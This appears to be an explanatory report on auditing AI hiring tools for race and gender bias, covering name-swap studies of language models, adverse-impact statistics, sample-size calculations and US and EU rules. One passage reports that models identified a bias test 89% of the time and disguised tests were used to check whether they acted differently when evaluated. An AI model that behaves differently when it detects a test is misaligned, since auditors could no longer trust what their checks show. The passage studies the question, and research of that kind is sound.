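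None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training, which teaches a model to give acceptable answers, first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, and GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023.

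The gaps by race were small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest, with a ratio of about 0.93. Only Claude 3 Haiku fell below the rule's 0.8 threshold, and it did so on gender: it accepted roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of about 0.79.

A model can give different answers for the two names in many pairs and still show a small overall gap. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, or nearly 12%. Of those, 1,382 favored the white name and 1,421 favored the Black name, so the differences almost canceled out. Some of them may be random variation in the model's output, and others may be responses to particular names.

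Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less in five models from 2026. Three were commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra), and two had downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 applicant profiles with 40 names in each of three fields: hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

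One possible explanation is that the models recognize a bias test and respond by treating the candidates equally. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one résumé under four names and asked what the request was for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. But they gave equal rankings when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood too, so the ties may have nothing to do with race.

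The researchers therefore also disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates and balancing the names across them. With the test disguised this way, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers mentioned fairness, and the researchers still found no significant gap by race. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured, or larger.

### How the setting and the job change the result

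Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain instructions, and an employer's may be much longer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that this can affect the results. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on information technology résumés and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, there was almost no gap. When they added a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, these three models accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Across all settings and models, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black and female candidates.

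The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Even without names, other cues affected the results. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with alumni networks, several models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

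Changing the models internally worked better than instructing them. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of internal activity that best separated Black from white candidates and men from women, and held each at the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. This method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

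The direction of the bias can also depend on what the researcher asks the model to do. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, and every model's estimates were 1 to 3% higher on average for the male versions.

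The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", which an employer could reasonably treat as different experience. When the wording was identical, the name, title and pronouns alone raised men's estimates in three of four models that acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that acted as a senior expert.

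The result most like the one at pymetrics concerns gender and occupation, and comes from a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and models then scored them. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). An audit that pooled all 98 occupations would therefore have missed that women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

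There is less evidence on whether racial gaps vary in this way. Gao and colleagues report one figure per model across all the postings. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports effects of race for some combinations of model and job type but not others. With so many combinations, a few effects would probably appear by chance.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name-swap test measures how a tool responds to a sign of race when the rest of the résumé stays the same. An adverse-impact analysis compares the tool's selection rates across racial groups of real applicants, whose résumés differ in many ways. In legal terms, the first is closer to disparate treatment and the second to disparate impact.

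A tool can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job. Tool A ignores names and recommends everyone who has done an unpaid internship, which 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants have. Tool B recommends everyone with enough experience, except that it rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants with Black names. In its applicant pool, 60 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants have enough experience. For the name-swap test, a researcher runs all 200 résumés through each tool twice, first under white names and then under Black names:

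| | Under white names | Under Black names | Name-swap ratio | Actual white applicants | Actual Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Tool B | 140 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.75 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |

Tool A has an adverse impact that swapping names would not reveal, and that impact may be unlawful if the job doesn't require an unpaid internship. Tool B discriminates by name, but a New York City bias audit would show equal rates.

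pymetrics was like Tool A. Its models would have passed any name-swap test perfectly, including at the 82 positions that failed for Black applicants. The reassuring results from newer language models therefore don't show that tools built on them avoid the problem in the Stanford-led study.

### Tests on real applications

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Johann Gaebler and colleagues ran both tests on the same applications, from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. If the district had interviewed only those rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have had higher selection rates than white applicants. If it had also interviewed those rated 4, white applicants would have had the highest rate. The sample was too small to estimate these gaps precisely.

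The name swap gave a more consistent result. Across eight models, Black, Hispanic and Asian names generally received somewhat higher ratings than white names, and women's names received higher ratings than men's. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications hardly changed the impact ratios, so most of the difference between the groups' selection rates must have come from the rest of the application. The models could often work out an applicant's race and gender from what remained.

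Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had a larger sample. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. They removed the names and other personal details, had nine language models score each application, and counted scores at or above a model's median as a selection. Eightfold's own product, Match Score, went through the same test. These are the selection rates for the larger racial groups and for Native Americans, who had the lowest rates with both language models:

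| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 71.7% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% | 66.3% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% | 66.9% |

For eight of the nine language models, the lowest ratio for any racial group was below 0.8. The ninth, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.809. Some of these results are uncertain. For example, the margin of error for GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 extends well above 0.8. But o3-mini's ratio of 0.640 is below 0.8 even after allowing for the margin of error.

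The pattern differs from the one at pymetrics. Asian applicants had the highest rates with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and the gap between Black and white applicants was small, with ratios of about 0.96 and 0.94. Both models would easily have passed a comparison of only those two groups.

Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias in the language models, but their data can't establish that. The models never saw a name, so they may have responded to other signs of race, to real differences in experience, or to differences in the jobs each group applied for.

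Match Score's lowest ratio by race was 0.957, and it also predicted more accurately who would get an interview or an offer. Eightfold has an interest in that result. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when deciding whom to interview, the ratings also helped produce the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

Eightfold's ratios pool many industries and roles, as pymetrics's audits did, so some jobs could fail even where the pooled ratio is 0.957. No one appears to have published a job-by-job analysis, like the one by Bommasani and colleagues, of any tool that uses a language model. Eightfold's sample is probably too small for such an analysis, because few jobs in it are likely to have 30 applicants whose race is known.

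## Auditing each job separately: what it takes and who requires it

To check a hiring tool job by job, an employer needs figures its vendor may never have provided and more applicants than many jobs attract. Among the main US and European rules on hiring tools, only the federal Uniform Guidelines call for impact figures for each job, and the EEOC plans to withdraw its part of them.

### What the researchers want from regulators

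Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations, mainly for the United States. They want regulators and auditors to measure adverse impact for each position, even when a vendor's data cover many employers. The existing legal standard already applies to each job, so this would not require a new one.

They also want agencies to find out whether the same people are being rejected by multiple employers. Companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce demographics to the EEOC, but only as totals, so these reports can't be used to follow an applicant from one company to another. Agencies could instead track how long job searches last in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, or use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases. The survey is a weak substitute because long job searches have many causes. A vendor's database would show the rejections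 directly, but only at that vendor's clients.

The third recommendation is to monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms. This dependence carries risks besides discrimination. An outage at a large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers, and competition for workers could weaken if rival companies hire through one vendor, especially if it trains its models on their combined data. Market share would be a poor measure of this dependence because one vendor's models can give the same applicant different results, and different vendors' models can reject the same people.

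Finally, legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as the European Union already does for online platforms with at least 45 million users there. The case for a requirement is stronger now that other vendors have seen the result of pymetrics sharing its records voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. A law that covered only existing data would still let vendors avoid scrutiny by not asking about race.

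### What employers can do now

"Everything feels quite voluntary right now," Bana told HCAMag, and she suggested three steps employers could take on their own. One is to require the vendor, by contract, to report selection rates by position and demographic group. Employers should also ask for the date of every change to the model and the number of applicants, because an impact ratio of 0.75 is much stronger evidence of a disparity with 4,000 applicants than with 40.

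Employers could also link screening scores to later job performance to see whether people with higher scores do better work. Most employers keep these records in separate systems. The comparison also leaves out applicants the tool rejected, since they rarely get hired.

Bana's remaining suggestion would fill that gap. The employer occasionally advances a small random sample of applicants the tool would have rejected and tracks how they do. If they do as well as the applicants the tool favored, the tool is rejecting people without good reason.

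The sample would have to be fairly large. An average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the models rejected about 1,000 of them. Advancing 5% of those would mean 50 extra interviews. If one in ten led to a hire, the employer would have five new employees, too few to say much about performance. Interview results would be useful sooner, as long as the interviewers didn't know which candidates came from the random sample. To learn whether the tool makes more mistakes about Black applicants than about white ones, an employer would probably have to combine data from several years or many jobs.

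### How many applicants a job needs

With 30 applicants in each of two groups, only a very large gap is statistically significant. If about half of all applicants are recommended, the $z$ test described earlier requires a gap of about 25 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5\left(\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}\right)} \approx 0.25$$

Suppose a tool recommends 18 of 30 white applicants for a job. The job fails if the tool recommends 10 of 30 Black applicants but passes if it recommends 11, even though the impact ratio is then only 0.61.

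The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the true selection rates are $s_1$ and $s_2$, with an average of $\bar{s}$, the number of applicants needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}+0.84\sqrt{s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)}\right)^2}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

For a tool that recommends 60% of white applicants, the formula gives these results:

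| True rate for Black applicants | True impact ratio | Needed in each group for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 30 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.80 | 270 | 15% |
| 42% | 0.70 | 120 | 28% |
| 36% | 0.60 | 67 | 46% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 42 | 65% |

These figures cover only statistical significance. The Stanford-led study also required a measured ratio below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured one will be above 0.8 about half the time, however many people apply. With 270 applicants in each group, a job has roughly an 80% chance of failing both parts of the test only if its true ratio is about 0.75.

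An audit can detect the same gap with fewer Black applicants if the job has more white applicants. If a job has four times as many white applicants as Black ones, about 170 Black applicants are enough to detect the gap between 60% and 48%. But the 690 pymetrics positions that passed for Black applicants averaged at most 166 Black applications each, and a few large positions probably account for many of those. A pass at one of the smaller positions is therefore weak evidence that the model treated Black applicants equally.

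An audit can make this clear by giving a range for each ratio. If the tool recommended $k_1$ of $n_1$ applicants in the most-selected group and $k_2$ of $n_2$ in the other, an approximate 95% range for the ratio $r$ is

$$r \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

For a job where the tool recommended 24 of 40 white applicants and 22 of 40 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.34, so "inconclusive" would be a more accurate verdict than "pass."

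### Combining data without hiding failures

An auditor with too few applicants for one job can combine them with applicants for similar jobs. Grouping jobs by occupation is too broad, since averages by occupation hid most of the failures at pymetrics. Grouping jobs that share a model is better, because the model applies the same criteria to every applicant. Even then, the applicants and the impact ratio may differ from job to job.

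Combining applicants across jobs can also create a gap that no single job has. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 80% of each group for one job and 40% of each group for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the combined acceptance rates are 72% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although both groups have the same acceptance rate within each job.

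The Mantel-Haenszel test avoids this by comparing the groups within each job before adding up the differences:

$$z = \frac{\sum_j (n_j p_j - k_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \dfrac{n_j m_j\, p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j+m_j-1}}}$$

At job $j$, $n_j$ is the number of Black applicants, $k_j$ is how many of them the tool recommended, $m_j$ is the number of white applicants, and $p_j$ is the selection rate for both groups together. If a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants at each of ten jobs, with 30 applicants per group at each job, then each job has a $z$ of about 0.9, which is far from significant, but the combined $z$ is about 2.9. If five of the ten jobs favored Black applicants by the same amount instead, the combined $z$ would be zero. The test can therefore detect a small gap that recurs across jobs, but it can't show that any one job is free of bias.

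Combining several years of data for one job is safer, as long as the model stays the same. Suppose a job draws 60 Black and 60 white applicants a year, and the tool recommends 60% of both groups for two years. The vendor then retrains the model, and the rate for Black applicants drops to 36%. The third year fails on its own, with a ratio of 0.60 and a $z$ of about 2.6, but the job passes over all three years combined, with a ratio of 0.87. An auditor should start a new count whenever the model changes.

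A *multilevel model* is a compromise between separate and pooled results. It moves each job's measured gap $g_j$ toward the average gap $\bar{g}$, and moves small jobs the most:

$$\hat{g}_j = w_j g_j + (1-w_j)\bar{g}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is how much the true gaps vary between jobs, and $\sigma_j$ is the random error in the measured gap for job $j$. Suppose the average gap is 5 points, $\tau$ is 10 points, and a job has a measured gap of 20 points, with 60% of white applicants recommended. With 500 applicants in each group, the estimated gap is 18.6 points. With 30 in each group, it shrinks to 10.6 points, which raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.82. This adjustment is reasonable on average, because when a job with few applicants has a large measured gap, part of that gap is usually due to chance. But it makes a job with few applicants and a real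 20-point gap look acceptable. Multilevel models are therefore better for estimating how many of a vendor's jobs have a problem than for deciding whether a particular job does.

### False alarms and missing answers

A vendor that tests hundreds of jobs will get some false alarms, nearly all of them for jobs with few applicants. With 500 applicants in each group and rates near 60%, chance almost never produces the 12-point gap needed for a ratio below 0.8. With 30 in each group, any statistically significant gap also puts the ratio below 0.8.

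Correcting for the number of tests removes most false alarms, but like pooling, it can hide failing jobs. A gap that is significant when a vendor tests one job may not be significant when it tests hundreds. At pymetrics, 54 positions failed for Black applicants before the correction but not after it. A vendor could retest such jobs on the next group of applicants, where a job with no real gap would have at most about a one-in-40 chance of failing again.

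Missing data on race make small samples even smaller. Only 3.7% of the applications in the study came from people recorded as Black. At that rate, a position would need about 7,300 applications, three times the average, to include 270 from Black applicants. If everyone had reported their race, in the same proportions as those who did, about 3,000 applications would be enough.

Employers could recover some of the missing answers about race, since many ask about it on their own application forms and could match the replies to the vendor's scores. Guessing race from names is less reliable because it puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not try to fill in missing answers.

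### What a vendor can do after a job fails

The vendor can lower the cutoff for everyone. For example, a tool might recommend 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier examples, a cutoff that passes about 71% of white applicants would pass 57% of Black applicants, raising the ratio to 0.8. This works only if the ratio starts slightly below 0.8. If the tool recommended 60% and 31%, close to the average gap at the failing pymetrics positions, it would have to pass 91% of white applicants to reach 0.8.

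A new model is a better remedy for a large gap. pymetrics already searched for models that met the four-fifths rule, but it tested them on past players. It could have repeated the search using people who had applied for the job that failed the audit. The vendor should keep some of those applicants out of the search and test the final model on them, because a model chosen for its ratio in a small sample will often do worse with new people. If no model both predicts well and passes, the employer can validate the existing model or choose another way of screening.

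The vendor can't treat applicants differently by race. Title VII bans adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering test results based on race. Adding points to Black applicants' scores would therefore be illegal, even though it would close the gap at a job that fails the audit.

Retraining is easier to defend because the new model applies one set of criteria to everyone. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that employers may consider racial effects while designing a test, though a critic could still object that choosing a model for its racial results alters those results by race indirectly. The defense is weaker if the vendor rescores people who have already applied, because the Court required strong evidence that an employer would otherwise be liable before it could throw out completed results because of race. An employer would face less legal risk if it used the new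 model only for future applicants. If it wanted to reconsider past applicants, it could review everyone the old model rejected, regardless of race.

### What current rules require

| Rules | Start date | Main requirement | Results for each job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Uniform Guidelines | 1978 | Records of adverse impact | Yes, for larger employers |
| New York City | July 2023 | Published annual bias audit | No |
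| California employment regulations | October 2025 | No discriminatory effect; four years of records | Not specified |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No discriminatory effect; notice that the employer uses AI | Not specified |
| New Jersey | December 2025 (current rules) | No unjustified disparate impact | Not specified |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, records and human review | No |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Checks for bias, among other duties | Not specified |

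California, Illinois and New Jersey apply their discrimination laws to automated tools without requiring a bias audit. An applicant could still use results for a single job as evidence, and these state laws matter more now that federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. California gives employers the clearest incentive to test, because its regulations let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how thorough and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that had checked only a vendor's pooled ratio would have weak evidence of testing.

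In July 2026, California lawmakers were also advancing bills on testing and transparency for employers and developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Separate rules under the state's privacy law take effect on January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside them. Those rules mainly require notice and give individuals rights to opt out or get information, so they would not reveal a gap between groups.

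Colorado has moved away from the kind of law that might have required such testing. Its 2024 AI Act would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It mostly requires transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

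Colorado's law is stricter in one respect than New York City's, which applies only if an employer gives the software's output more weight than anything else. The Colorado attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that presume a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the process. The employer can rebut this with evidence that someone made an independent judgment, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). More employers will therefore find it hard to argue that their tools aren't covered, but the law still won't require them to calculate selection rates.

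Early enforcement may be light, since the attorney general's office has indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this policy doesn't bind the office and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

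### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats software for sorting job applications as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. When Bommasani and colleagues posted their study in May 2026, the main duties for such software were due to start on August 2. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

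Many existing tools may be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market by that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear how this applies to a vendor that trains a new model for each client. The vendor might be able to keep adding clients without meeting the new requirements if regulators treat the whole platform as one system, as BABL AI did in New York, but every new model would be covered if they treat each one as a separate system.

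Once the duties apply, vendors will have to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and prevent or correct them. The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or require results for each job. A vendor could try to comply by using pooled figures, although these would be a poor way to find those biases.

The July changes do make better audits easier in one way. European privacy law restricts the use of data on race, and the Act's exception for bias checks used to cover only vendors of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers employers that use those systems, though it doesn't require them to check for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Employers may use data on race only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it.

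They also must not share the data with other parties. An employer could presumably still publish selection rates for each group, since these don't identify anyone. But under this exception, an outside team could not get individual records of race like those pymetrics gave the Stanford-led researchers. The European Commission must publish guidance by September 2, 2027 on how vendors should monitor high-risk systems after release, including a voluntary template. It could use this guidance to recommend reporting results for each job.
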